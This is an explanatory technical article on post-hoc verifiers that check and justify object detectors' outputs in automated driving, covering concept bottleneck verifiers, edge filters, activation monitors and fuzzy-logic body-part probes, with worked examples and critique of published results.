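# Post-hoc verifiers that explain a perception network's decisions while running alongside it

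## What a perception verifier is and what it is asked to explain

A perception network is a neural network trained to turn sensor data into a description of a scene. The data may be camera images or readings from a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. The description may be labels, boxes around objects, or masks that mark which pixels belong to which thing. A perception verifier is a separate model that checks the network's outputs while the system is running and gives a justification for each verdict. The justification can be a set of named parts, a rule, a measurement, highlighted pixels or a sentence. When the verdict is negative, the verifier raises an alarm, and another part of the vehicle or robot has to act on it.

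### What a detector reports and how it goes wrong

Suppose an automated car is driving down a city street at 30 km/h. A pedestrian is about to step out from behind a car parked at the kerb, and a billboard a little further on shows a photograph of a car. The automated car has an object detector, a perception network that returns a list of the objects it finds in an image. Each entry has a bounding box (a rectangle in the image), a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. For this scene, the detector returns two entries: "car, 0.94" for the parked car and "car, 0.81" for the photograph. It returns no entry for the pedestrian.

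The car in the photograph is a false positive, an object that the detector reports but that is not there. The pedestrian is a false negative, a real object that the detector misses. To count such errors, researchers need ground truth, meaning boxes that people have drawn on the same images, and a rule for matching predicted boxes to drawn ones, since the two rarely coincide exactly. The usual rule relies on intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around a parked car is 200 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 40 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 16,000 of the 24,000 pixels they cover, an IoU of 0.67. With a shift of 80 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.43. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.5 as the typical threshold, so the 40-pixel shift passes and the 80-pixel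 shift fails. Under the definitions in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025), the failing box counts as two errors, a false positive because it matches no real object and a false negative because no box matches the real car. An object counted as missed may therefore be one that the detector found but boxed badly.

Feifel and colleagues argue that missing a pedestrian directly in front of the vehicle is more serious than missing one in a distant crowd. They set the boundary at 22 metres, the distance they calculate for automatic emergency braking at 30 km/h with 0.4 seconds of processing time. Among false positives, they consider "ghost detections", boxes unrelated to any pedestrian, the most disruptive, while an extra box on a real pedestrian does less harm.

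The confidence score is a poor warning sign of error. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) counts overconfidence, where a network gives a wrong output a high score, among the basic problems of neural networks. The score is even less help with the pedestrian because, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, a missed object has no confidence score.

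### One component acts and another checks

When a perception network is deployed, there is no ground truth, such as correct bounding boxes, to check its output against. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, describe run-time monitoring as checking a robot's performance under this condition, so that a failure can trigger a handover to a person or to a less capable but safe system. Ferreira and colleagues argue that a safety monitor also needs a recovery action, and they criticize most of the literature for stopping at error detection.

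The scheme is well established in aviation. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond et al., 2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex, highly optimised flight controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within limits that the simpler design could handle. If the checking component is small enough for engineers to prove correct and nothing else can interfere with it, the system's safety no longer depends on the complex component.

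Perception undermines this arrangement, because a checker that has to establish whether the road is clear must itself perceive the road. Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to be verifiable (simple enough to prove correct), tolerant (it intervenes only when it must) and sensitive (it prevents accidents across a wide range of normal conditions), and they argue that a conventional monitor cannot be all three at once. In snow, for example, a LiDAR monitor with a fixed limit on nearby reflections will either brake for snowflakes or miss a motorcycle that fills too little of the view, and an algorithm that can tell the two apart is probably too complicated to verify. They propose that the main controller supply evidence with every proposed action, so that the monitor only has to check that evidence. A verifier that is itself a trained network may instead be tolerant and sensitive, but it gives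 up much of the verifiability that made the aviation scheme attractive.

Recall and precision measure how well any such checker works. Suppose the detector makes 50 errors along the street and the checker raises 80 alarms, 40 of which each point to a different real error. The recall of the alarms is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and their precision is 40 out of 80, or 50%. Low recall leaves dangerous errors undetected, while low precision means many interventions are needless. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) treats each needless intervention as a loss of availability, because the vehicle stops using a perception component that was working.

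*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to a car. Several different detectors run in parallel, and one monitor excludes any whose output deviates too far from the others. A second monitor looks for objects unlike those in the training data. When it finds one, the car switches to a fallback that uses no learning and fits simple shapes, such as rectangles for vehicles, to clusters of LiDAR points. The last resort is an emergency stop. The billboard example also comes from Aslam and colleagues, who point out that a car that mistakes the picture for a moving vehicle may make an unnecessary manoeuvre.

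### A verdict without a reason, a reason without a verdict

Many monitors warn of an error without explaining it. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) attaches a small network to an already trained LiDAR detector. The network condenses the detector's activations, the numbers that its internal layers compute, into simple statistics over four successive frames. It then outputs a single number, the probability that the detector is missing at least one road user in the corridor ahead. In the test set, 918 of the 6,019 frames contained such a miss. When tuned to catch 95% of those, the monitor also raised an alarm in 75.9% of the frames without a miss. These figures imply that about 18% of its alarms would be right, compared with 15% for random alarms. The detector's own confidence did worse than chance as a warning signal, probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects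 and therefore have higher top scores. Even a correct alarm from TRIM does not identify the missed road user or its location, so it could be a pedestrian behind a parked car or a trailer forty metres ahead.

Offline explanation tools, by contrast, can explain errors but can't detect them while the car is driving. VISLIX, the system of Yan and colleagues, works on validation images with ground truth, so the errors are already known. It groups similar errors and uses language models to describe what may have caused them. In one case, a car detector had put a box around three barrels. A wider crop showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle sidecar, which probably confused the detector. This explanation helps an engineer who is about to retrain the detector, but VISLIX can't alert an automated car that the box on the billboard is wrong as the car drives past.

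A verifier is supposed to both explain a perception network's decisions and check them. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, call this "interpretable monitoring", in which a model that people can understand checks the output of one that they cannot. They distinguish it from surrogate models, which imitate a network to explain it, and from auxiliary explanations, which are by-products such as attention maps. The field was small when they searched the literature in September 2023. They list four of the 84 publications in their review as interpretable monitors of perception, and found no user study anywhere in the category.

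### Three questions in one sentence

Take a sentence that a verifier might attach to the parked car: "it is a car because it has wheels". Keser (2023), in *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception*, sketched output of this form for a verifier running parallel to the detector. A listener can take the sentence as an answer to any of three questions:

- Is there a car?
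- What led the verifier to its verdict?
- What led the network to output "car"?

The answers can differ. Suppose the detector responded to the dark strip of shadow under the parked car, while the verifier found two wheels. There is a car, and the wheels are the verifier's real reason, but the sentence is false as an account of the detector. Now suppose both models responded to the wheels in the billboard photograph. The sentence then describes both models correctly, even though there is no car.

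Keser defines plausibility as the degree to which a network's outputs agree with established domain knowledge or expected behaviour. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) describes a simple plausibility check, in which a monitor compares tracked objects with a model of physical motion and flags unrealistic speeds, accelerations or broken paths. Justifications can also be plausible, such as calling an object a car because it has wheels. But plausibility does not establish truth. A car-sized shape at the roadside looks ordinary until someone measures its depth and finds a flat board, and a truck lying on its side is really there even though it looks wrong.

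A justification is faithful if it agrees with whatever actually produced the network's output. Faithfulness concerns only the question about the network, and the fact that a justification makes sense is no evidence that it is faithful. Kuznietsov and colleagues make a related distinction when they call a decision justifiable if one can explain why it was good without explaining how the system computed it. They also warn that a system can produce something that looks like an explanation but does not reflect the causal chain behind the output.

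Which question matters depends on how the explanation will be used. Braking only depends on whether something is in the road, so a true alarm is enough even if the reason given for it is unfaithful. An investigator who wants to know why the car ignored a correct detection after an alarm needs the verifier's own reasons for raising it. An engineer repairing the detector needs a faithful account of what triggered its output, because collecting more pictures of wheels is wasted effort if the trigger was the shadow.

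Computer vision researchers had already distinguished two kinds of explanation along these lines. In *Explainable Observer-Classifier for Explainable Binary Decisions*, Alaniz and Akata (2019) use the term post-hoc rationalisation for cases where a second network justifies the decision maker's output. For instance, a language model might name the distinguishing features of an object that a vision model has classified. They compare this to the way people justify one another's behaviour, and they think it helps the end user. They use the term introspection for explanations that expose the decision maker's own process, for example through visualised features or saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an output. They expect introspection to help the practitioner who works on the model.

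A verifier's sentence about wheels is by default a rationalisation. It may happen to be faithful, but nothing in the arrangement makes it so.

Alaniz and Akata's system shows the limits of introspection. Its classifier never receives the image. It sends yes/no queries, such as whether the object is furry or has whiskers, to a second component, the observer, which does receive the image. Because the classifier uses only the answers, the chain of answers is a faithful record of how it reached the class. However, the observer's answers come from an ordinary image network that is as opaque as any other. Training pushes them towards attributes that people have assigned to whole classes rather than to single pictures, so the observer could learn to answer yes to "whiskers" for a cat whose face is out of view. Similarly, a model may mention wheels because cars generally have them, without having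 found any in the image.

Saliency maps can have this problem too. Kuznietsov and colleagues caution against treating "important" features as causes, since people can often alter them without changing the prediction. A justification's faithfulness needs to be tested, typically by changing the supposed cause and observing the output.

### What a verifier can read and when engineers add it

Rahman and colleagues sort monitors by where they operate in the perception pipeline. Input validation checks the same sensor data that the network receives. It could detect water drops on the camera lens before the detector has processed anything, and it does not depend on which detector the car uses. Ferreira and colleagues observe that this independence is also a weakness, because it is hard to predict where a particular network will fail without looking at it. Activation inspection, which TRIM uses,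 reads the network's internal layers. These layers contain a lot of information, but there is no agreed way to choose among them, and results vary between datasets. Output evaluation examines the finished list of boxes, classes and scores. It can compare the list with earlier frames or with another sensor, and often takes little compute. A monitor may combine several of these approaches.

Rahman and colleagues also distinguish monitors by how they are trained. Explicit monitors learn from records of the network's successes and failures. Implicit monitors don't need such records and look for signs of error, such as a pedestrian who is visible to one camera of a stereo pair but not detected in the other's image.

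A black-box verifier has access only to the network's inputs and outputs, while a white-box verifier can also read its activations. With black-box access, the only way to investigate why the detector reported a car is to experiment, for example by covering the wheels in the image and checking whether the detector still reports "car". Each test requires another run of the detector. White-box access provides more evidence, but finding information about wheels in the activations does not prove that the detector used it.

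Engineers add a post-hoc verifier to a finished network, which they do not retrain. The verifier can be black-box or white-box; TRIM, for example, is white-box because it reads the network's activations. In an ante-hoc design, the explanation is part of the network from the start. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first scores named concepts such as "wheel" and "window" and then decides the class from those scores alone. Kuznietsov and colleagues rate ante-hoc methods as generally more trustworthy and easier to verify, but applicable to fewer systems. The reasons for choosing a post-hoc verifier are largely practical. Ferreira and colleagues note that a separate safety team can develop an external monitor later, while changing a monitor trained jointly with the network means retraining everything, which is poorly suited to building on ready-made open models.

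### Why most of the cases come from driving

Cars need semantic perception and have very little room for error. A laser rangefinder can stop a factory robot before it touches anything, without identifying the obstacle. On a street, Ferreira and colleagues point out, stopping fully for every sensed object would be far too conservative, so the emergency brake has to distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, which takes a learned model. But no one can write down in advance what such a model should do. Aslam and colleagues observe that established safety standards assume complete requirements, whereas a pedestrian's appearance, in every posture and light, is hard to specify in terms of pixels.

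Road testing alone is an impractical way to show that an autonomous vehicle is safe. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 275 million miles of driving to show with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles have a lower fatality rate than human drivers, and any change to the software invalidates the evidence collected so far. One response is to check each output while the car is driving. Keser argues that passengers also need an immediate explanation when the car brakes sharply for something they cannot see.

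Driving is also a convenient setting for building verifiers. Many test vehicles carry both cameras and LiDAR, so a verifier can check a camera-based detector using evidence the detector never used. Public datasets such as nuScenes and CityPersons also provide thousands of street images or scans with hand-labelled road users, which researchers can use to measure how often a verifier is right or wrong.

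## A concept classifier that re-examines each detected object

In a plan for a doctorate, Keser sketched a verifier that completes the sentence "It is a car, because …" and divided the work into three stages. The first is a "post-hoc plausibility verifier", and the second is an ante-hoc version built into the network. In the third, several vehicles pool their views of a scene to help check the output of each vehicle's network.

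Keser also explains in the plan why the first stage is not enough. Because the network's output activates the verifier, the verifier examines only what the network has already reported. In the street scene with the billboard, it would receive the boxes around the parked car and the photograph, but nothing for the missed pedestrian. It can therefore catch false positives but not false negatives. Keser expected the built-in version to reduce both. However, the first stage has this limit because detections trigger the verifier, not because the two models are separate. A separate model that runs on every image, whatever the detector reports, can also warn of missed objects, and Keser's later work does this without building anything into the detector.

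### From a box to an alarm

A system for the first stage appeared in the same year. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, built a black-box verifier for camera images. It needs only the image and the detector's list of boxes and classes, and it processes each box in four steps:

1. It cuts the contents of the box out of the image and resizes the crop to a standard size.
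2. A filter turns the crop into a single-channel edge image, which removes much of the information about colour and lighting.
3. A small concept bottleneck model scores ten parts in the edge image and then decides on a class from those ten scores alone.
4. The verifier compares this class with the detector's class and raises an alarm if they differ.

Five of the parts belong to people (head, arm, torso, leg and hand) and five to cars (wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate). Suppose the crop of the parked car gets high scores for wheel, window and door, and scores near zero for the body parts. The classifier then outputs "car", which matches the detector's answer, so there is no alarm. If the detector had put a pedestrian box around a rubbish bin, the body-part scores should all be low, and the mismatch should raise an alarm. The car on the billboard would probably pass, because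 the photograph shows wheels and windows and the system does not measure depth.

Keser and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a detector with an independent second model is a well-known check. But the second model is usually another opaque network, which a safety assessor must also examine. They therefore make the second model small and give it an intermediate layer that people can read.

Keser and colleagues test only two classes, person and car, and do not explain how the classifier treats a crop that contains neither. If it had to choose between the two, a false pedestrian box around a bin would raise an alarm only if the classifier classified the bin as a car.

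### How the bottleneck learns the parts

The model in the third step follows the design proposed in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) for turning any image classifier into one that works through named concepts. A first network, g, turns the image x into a list of concept scores, g(x). A second network, f, makes the prediction, f(g(x)), from those scores alone. In the verifier, g is a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, and f has three layers.

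Training requires images with two kinds of label, one for the class and one for the presence or absence of each part. Keser and colleagues took theirs from Broden, a dataset with labelled object parts, and trained both networks together to minimise a joint loss:

total loss = class loss + λ × (sum of the ten part losses)

Each loss measures how far an output is from its label, and the weight λ sets how much the part losses count. As λ approaches zero, the part losses disappear and the model becomes an ordinary classifier with a layer of ten numbers in the middle. Nothing then makes the number in the "wheel" position respond to wheels. If λ is very large, g in effect learns the parts without regard to the class, and f predicts the class from the resulting scores.

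For values in between, the class loss also shapes the part scores. Koh and colleagues measured the effect on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour as concepts. Joint training misclassified 19.9% of the test images, compared with 24.3% when g learned the concepts first and 17.5% for an ordinary network. Joint training is more accurate than concepts-first training because the class task can adjust the concept scores, but this also allows a score to carry information that its name does not express. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) calls this information leakage and describes concepts-first training as a way to reduce it, while audits such as *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) measure how much class information the scores contain. Keser and colleagues chose joint training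 and kept "the original" weighting, but Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for birds and λ = 1 for grading knee X-rays, so the verifier's λ is uncertain.

A bottleneck also lets people edit the scores. In the X-ray example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact can correct that score and watch the predicted severity change. An engineer could do the same with the verifier by setting "wheel" to zero, running f again and checking whether the answer is still "car". This would directly test whether the verifier's answer depended on the wheels, and it would take little compute because f is tiny and the image needs no further processing. Keser and colleagues mention such editing as an advantage of the design but report no experiment with it.

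### Edges instead of colours

Broden's photographs differ from images from a car's camera, which also change at dusk or in fog. Keser and colleagues put a filter in front of the bottleneck to make the part scores less sensitive to such differences. Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021) introduced the filter in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior* so that a network trained on daytime photographs could work at night without night-time training images.

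The filter uses a physical model of how materials reflect light. It estimates three quantities from each pixel's red, green and blue values: the brightness, E, and two that describe the colour spectrum. It then measures how sharply each quantity changes across the image and divides the result by the local brightness. For brightness itself, this gives the ratio Eₓ/E, where Eₓ is the rate of change in the horizontal direction. Suppose a sleeve has a brightness of 120 and the wall behind it 80. The difference is 40 and the average is 100, so the ratio is 0.4. If the light is halved, the values fall to 60 and 40, the difference to 20 and the average to 50. The ratio is still 0.4, so the classifier receives the same edge signal. The filter combines the horizontal and vertical ratios for all three quantities into one edge strength per pixel.

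The filter has a single trainable setting, σ, which controls how much it smooths the image when detecting edges. A larger σ removes more noise but also more detail. In experiments by Lengyel and colleagues, the filter raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on night-time photographs of ten kinds of object from 48.3% to 59.7% and left its daytime accuracy about the same.

The verifier's "colour-invariant" filter cancels only the light's intensity, and a shadow on the road still produces an edge. Lengyel and colleagues tested several variants, some of which also cancel shadows or the colour of the light, but this one was the most accurate in their tests and in preliminary ones by Keser and colleagues. The strength of the edge between a face and its background still depends on how much light the skin reflects, so Keser and colleagues go too far when they write that the filter rules out biases based on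 colour, such as skin colour, "by design".

On clean Broden test images, the filter lowers accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points for any of the ten parts. Accuracy with the filter ranges from 90.4% for legs to 94.8% for licence plates. Because correct "absent" answers count towards accuracy, a part that rarely appears can score highly even if the model often misses it. Keser and colleagues do not report how often each part appears.

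They then degraded the test images with nine kinds of artificial corruption, at severity level three of five, and measured how often the model got the class right. The table shows some of the results in per cent.

| Corruption | People, no filter | People, with filter | Cars, no filter | Cars, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | 87.4 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
| Brightness | 33.9 | 85.7 | 64.9 | 88.8 |
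| Fog | 34.6 | 84.7 | 69.4 | 87.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 35.2 | 75.2 | 70.0 | 81.7 |
| Shot noise | 34.3 | 65.5 | 42.1 | 74.6 |
| Snow | 35.3 | 65.4 | 68.3 | 77.9 |

The filter makes a large difference, especially for the lighting changes it was designed to cancel. But without it, the figures for people are oddly constant, staying between 33.0% and 35.3% across all nine corruptions, even though fog, blur and a change in brightness damage an image in very different ways. A model that gave nearly the same answer for every corrupted image would produce this pattern, so the unfiltered model may have been an unusually weak baseline, in which case the comparison exaggerates what the filter contributes. Keser and colleagues also conclude that the model can still predict the concepts in corrupted images, but their results cover only the class. They give no part accuracies for fog or snow, where a listener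 would most want to know whether "it has an arm" is true.

### False boxes on COCO and KITTI

For the first test on a real detector, Keser and colleagues used the verifier as trained on Broden, without changing it. They applied it to the output of YOLOv5, a widely used detector, on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. They then counted how many hallucinated objects it caught, meaning boxes that overlap no labelled object of the same class. A check based on parts should work best on this kind of error, since a box without a person in it should contain no heads or arms.

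The verifier raised an alarm for only 4% of about 3,000 hallucinated people and 12% of the hallucinated cars. Its precision for people was 20% to 23%, depending on the evaluation setting, so it caught about 120 hallucinated people and raised more than 400 false alarms.

Keser and colleagues then inspected more than 50 of the hallucinations that had raised no alarm. Most resulted from missing, inaccurate or inconsistent labels, even in a version of COCO with improved annotations. If the detector correctly boxes a person whom the annotators overlooked, the evaluation records a hallucination and counts the verifier's correct acceptance of the box as a miss. The true recall is therefore higher than 4%, but it is hard to know by how much, because the sample covers a small fraction of the nearly 2,900 unflagged cases and Keser and colleagues describe no similar inspection of the alarms. Even if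 nine in ten of the unflagged cases were labelling faults and all 120 flagged hallucinations were genuine, recall would only be about 29%. Keser and colleagues suggest that the verifier might be useful for checking labels.

The second test used KITTI, a dataset of street images, and SqueezeDet, a compact 2017 detector for driving. This time Keser and colleagues counted all false positives, including badly placed boxes on real objects. A pedestrian box was false if its IoU with the true box was below 0.5, and for cars the threshold was 0.7. Without further training, the verifier caught 1% of the false pedestrian boxes and 7% of the false car boxes. Its alarms were mostly right, with a precision of 0.83 for pedestrians and 0.96 for cars.

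Low recall is to be expected for misplaced boxes. If a box has slipped halfway off a pedestrian, the crop still contains a head and an arm, so both models classify it as "person" and no alarm is raised. The crop also can't show whether the box is misplaced, because KITTI and COCO usually box only the visible part of an object. A crop with half a person in it may come from a correct box around someone standing behind a van or a misplaced box around someone in full view. Only the surroundings can distinguish the two, and the first step crops them out. Keser and colleagues propose, as future work, adding a small margin around each box.

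Training the verifier on the detector's own mistakes raised its recall. Keser and colleagues ran SqueezeDet on half of KITTI, about 3,731 images, marked each predicted box as a false positive or not, and trained the verifier further on the resulting crops. On the other half, its recall for false pedestrian boxes rose from 0.01 to 0.95, while precision fell from 0.83 to 0.72. The tuned verifier flags 95 of every 100 false pedestrian boxes, along with about 37 correct ones. For cars, it flags 56 of every 100 false boxes, along with about 13 correct ones.

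A needless alarm flags a box that correctly marks a real pedestrian. Keser and colleagues list discarding the detection among the possible responses to an alarm. A car that did this would create 37 false negatives for every 95 false boxes it removed. How serious that is depends on the number of correct boxes, which they do not report. Losing 37 out of 10,000 correctly detected pedestrians might be tolerable, but losing 37 out of 200 would not be.

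### Whose reasons the parts are

The detector processes the whole image in colour, while the verifier processes an edge image of one crop, using a model trained on other photographs. The wheels and windows therefore explain why the verifier accepted the parked car, but not necessarily why the detector detected it. The verifier's concept bottleneck model has no access to the detector's activations and is not trained to imitate the detector. It therefore does not match the description in Keser's doctoral plan, which presents concept bottleneck models as a simplified picture of what a perception network has learned.

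The classifier usually raises an alarm because something is missing. An explanation such as "no head, arm, torso, leg or hand" could help a passenger understand why the car disregarded a supposed pedestrian, but it doesn't help an engineer work out why the detector reported one.

After tuning, the part scores may not explain even the verifier's own decisions. The tuned model has to decide whether SqueezeDet's box would count as an error, rather than whether a crop shows a person, and a box can be wrong even when every body part is in view. The new crops were labelled as right or wrong boxes, and Keser and colleagues mention no part labels for them. Without part labels, only the class loss can guide the training, as when λ is zero, and nothing makes a score track the part it is named after. The "leg" score could then have come to measure something else, such as whether the lower edge of the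 box cuts through the body. The scores would have kept their meaning if g was fixed during tuning, but Keser and colleagues do not report whether it was, nor any part accuracy afterwards. The part accuracies of 90% to 95% therefore describe the verifier before tuning, while the recall of 0.95 describes it after.

Tuning also weakens the argument for a black-box design. Keser and colleagues criticise monitors made for one network because engineers have to adapt them whenever the network changes. The tuned verifier still takes only boxes and images as input, but it has learned SqueezeDet's typical mistakes. A new detector will make different ones, so engineers would at least have to retest the verifier and probably retune it.

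Keser and colleagues expected the verifier to run in real time but left measuring its speed to future work. They reason that a ResNet-18 is small compared with a modern detector, that it processes only the detected boxes, and that the crops can run in parallel. This is plausible for a street with five boxes, but less obviously so for a crowded crossing with eighty, because the work grows with the number of boxes.

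### After 2023

Some researchers kept the named concepts. Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, added a component that detects human body parts to a person detector. This reduced the number of missed people by a factor of up to 9 compared with a detector trained only on whole persons. Body parts can thus help with false negatives too, provided that the system can search for them without first detecting a person. Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, ranked concepts by how strongly an image activates them and used the ranking to detect and explain a classifier's failures. Their method lowered the rate of false positives by 3.7% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and by 9% on the satellite images of EuroSAT. However, it checks the classification of an entire image, whereas a driving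 verifier has to check each of many objects.

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) comes closer to the 2023 design. Its first module proposes objects and crops them. A pretrained model then describes each crop and the full image using a large general vocabulary of concepts, so no one has to label parts such as wheels or arms. On a test that requires reasoning about combinations of objects, such as a pair of pets, accuracy rose from 58.8% with whole-image concepts alone to 68.8% when object concepts were added. The system is a classifier and does not check a detector's output. It would also need improvement before it could serve as a verifier on the road, because cropping sometimes produces noisy concepts, particularly for small objects such as a pedestrian forty metres away. Adding up the scores of all crops works well for classification but can obscure which object a concept belongs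 to. Keeping the scores separate preserves that link but lowers accuracy somewhat.

Keser's research later moved from single boxes to whole images. The 2023 paper had dismissed the search for unfamiliar inputs as a mere proxy for finding false positives, since detectors also fail on familiar ones. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan et al., 2025) used large pretrained image models to search for such inputs by measuring how much a camera image resembles the training data. Discarding the least familiar images improved the results of a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. This kind of monitor does not depend on any detection, but its output is a familiarity score for the whole image, which does not identify parts or objects.

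*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) trains a monitor to predict missed people directly. The monitor compares a detector's activations with a general-purpose vision model's description of the same image, and treats disagreement as a warning. The detector found 64.3% of the labelled people in the COCO test images. When the monitor was set to reject 5% of the images in which nobody was missed, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. The gain came from setting aside images in which the detector was likely to fail. The monitor measures disagreement as the angle between two lists of 64 numbers, and that angle is the only explanation for a rejection.

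Layer Feature Attention (*LFA*; Keser and Knoll, 2026) is a white-box monitor that also predicts missed objects. Keser and Knoll now count concept-based checks among the methods that need extra supervision or unreliable cues, so they use the detector's activations instead. Their monitor takes activations from four successive layers of a trained detector and averages each layer's activations over the whole image. A small attention module learns how much weight to give each layer and combines the four averages, and a classifier then predicts whether the detector has missed anything. To train the monitor, Keser and Knoll ran the detector on labelled images and marked every image in which at least one vehicle or person had no matching box of the right class with an IoU of 0.5 or more. They did not retrain the detector, so the design is post-hoc, yet it addresses the false negatives that the 2023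 verifier could not catch even in principle and that the doctoral plan had assigned to a built-in design.

Keser and Knoll tested the monitor with two detectors on KITTI and on BDD100K, a larger set of driving images with more varied weather and light. Their main measure is AUROC, the probability that the monitor scores a random image with a miss higher than a random image without one. A perfect monitor reaches 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Their monitor scored between 0.72 and 0.91 across the four combinations of detector and dataset, higher than three earlier methods in each. With one of the detectors on KITTI, however, it overlooked 21% of the images with a miss, while a simpler method that reads only the last layer overlooked 6%. With the other detector on KITTI, it overlooked 20%, and the published scores imply that about 62% of its alarms were right. Some of the wrong alarms again came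 from the labels, for example when annotators had left out distant vehicles.

The monitor has 1.8 million parameters, and Keser and Knoll report that it runs in less than a millisecond. Its explanation is a weight for each layer of the detector. On KITTI, half of the weight went to the second layer, and on BDD100K two thirds went to the third, perhaps because deeper layers are less sensitive to changes in weather and light. Engineers can use the weights to learn where in the detector the warning signs tend to be, but the weights do not identify the missed object or its position. Keser and Knoll describe them as a measure of relevance that the classification itself does not use.

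## Body-part probes inside a detector, checked against logical rules

*Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022) describes a white-box verifier, older than LFA, that can also show what kind of object a detector has missed, and where. It searches a trained detector's activations for body parts and checks them against the detector's output using the rule that body parts belong to a person. If the arm of the pedestrian behind the parked car is visible above the bonnet and the detector reports no person there, the arm is evidence of a missed pedestrian, and the verifier can mark the pixels concerned. Unlike Keser's 2023 verifier, this one doesn't need a bounding box to start from.

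### Reading an arm from the activations

Inside a detector, an image becomes a series of grids in which each cell holds a list of numbers about one patch of the image. A concept probe is a small model trained to read a named feature from those numbers. Schwalbe and colleagues use a very simple probe that multiplies each number in a cell by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Applying the same weights to every cell produces a coarse map of arms, for example, which the verifier enlarges to the size of the image. The detector's own weights do not change.

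To train the probes, Schwalbe and colleagues made body-part masks from COCO's annotations, which mark people's eyes and joints as points. They drew a disc for each eye, wrist and ankle, a thick line from shoulder to wrist for each arm, and another from hip to ankle for each leg. The discs and lines were 5% as wide as the person was tall. In Mask R-CNN, one of their two detectors, they read eyes, legs and ankles from one layer and arms and wrists from the next. The choice of layer also matters for other monitors. Yatbaz and colleagues note that the early layers of LiDAR detectors are more informative than the last ones because their finer spatial resolution suits sparse scans.

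### The rule as a formula

For a pixel p, the rule used in the main experiments is:

F(p) = (eye(p) ∨ arm(p) ∨ wrist(p) ∨ leg(p) ∨ ankle(p)) → person(p)

The symbol ∨ means "or" and the arrow means "implies". The five part scores come from the probes. For the person score, the verifier fills each of the detector's person boxes with that box's confidence. A more general version of the rule also accepts a person close to p, which helps when an enlarged arm map spills over the edge of a correct box. Schwalbe and colleagues left this version out of the main tests because it needs a lot of memory.

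In ordinary logic, every statement is true or false, so each score would first have to be converted using a threshold such as 0.5. An arm score of 0.51 would then count as much as 0.99, and a score of 0.49 would not count at all. Fuzzy logic keeps the scores as degrees of truth between 0 and 1 and replaces "or" and "implies" with arithmetic. Schwalbe and colleagues consider three versions, all of which agree with ordinary logic when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1.

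For a pixel on the pedestrian's sleeve, the arm probe gives 0.9 and the other probes give 0. The detector has a person box there, but its confidence is 0.1, too low for the detector to report it. The pixel's alarm score is 1 − F(p).

| Logic | a ∨ b | a → b | Truth of 0.9 → 0.1 | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | a + b − ab | 1 − a + ab | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, a + b) | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
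| Gödel | max(a, b) | max(1 − a, b) | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The three logics differ more when several probes give weak scores at the same pixel. If all five probes give 0.1, "some body part is here" has a truth value of 0.5 in Łukasiewicz logic, 0.41 in product logic and 0.1 in Gödel logic. Łukasiewicz logic can therefore turn a little noise in each probe into a noticeable alarm score.

All the implications in the table translate "a implies b" as "not a, or b". Fuzzy logic has a second family of implications, whose product version has the value b/a whenever b is smaller than a. If a patch of empty road has a part score of 0.02 and a person score of 0.01, this version gives a truth value of 0.5 and an alarm score of 0.5, although neither model has detected anything. The formula in the table gives an alarm score of 0.02. In preliminary experiments, the second family caused many false alarms even after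 Schwalbe and colleagues set the smallest part scores to zero, so they dropped it.

### From pixels to an alarm

The arithmetic only makes sense if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of pixels with an arm score of 0.9 really belong to arms. Schwalbe and colleagues calibrated the probes with a Laplace approximation, which replaces the single best set of probe weights with a range of plausible ones and so makes scores less extreme where the training data give them little support. They did not recalibrate the detector's person scores.

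The choice of training loss mattered more than this correction. With ordinary cross-entropy, the largest gap between score and actual frequency averaged about 0.15 for the Mask R-CNN probes, and calibration reduced it only to 0.14. With the Dice loss, which earlier work on such probes had used, the gap was 0.62 before calibration and 0.45 after.

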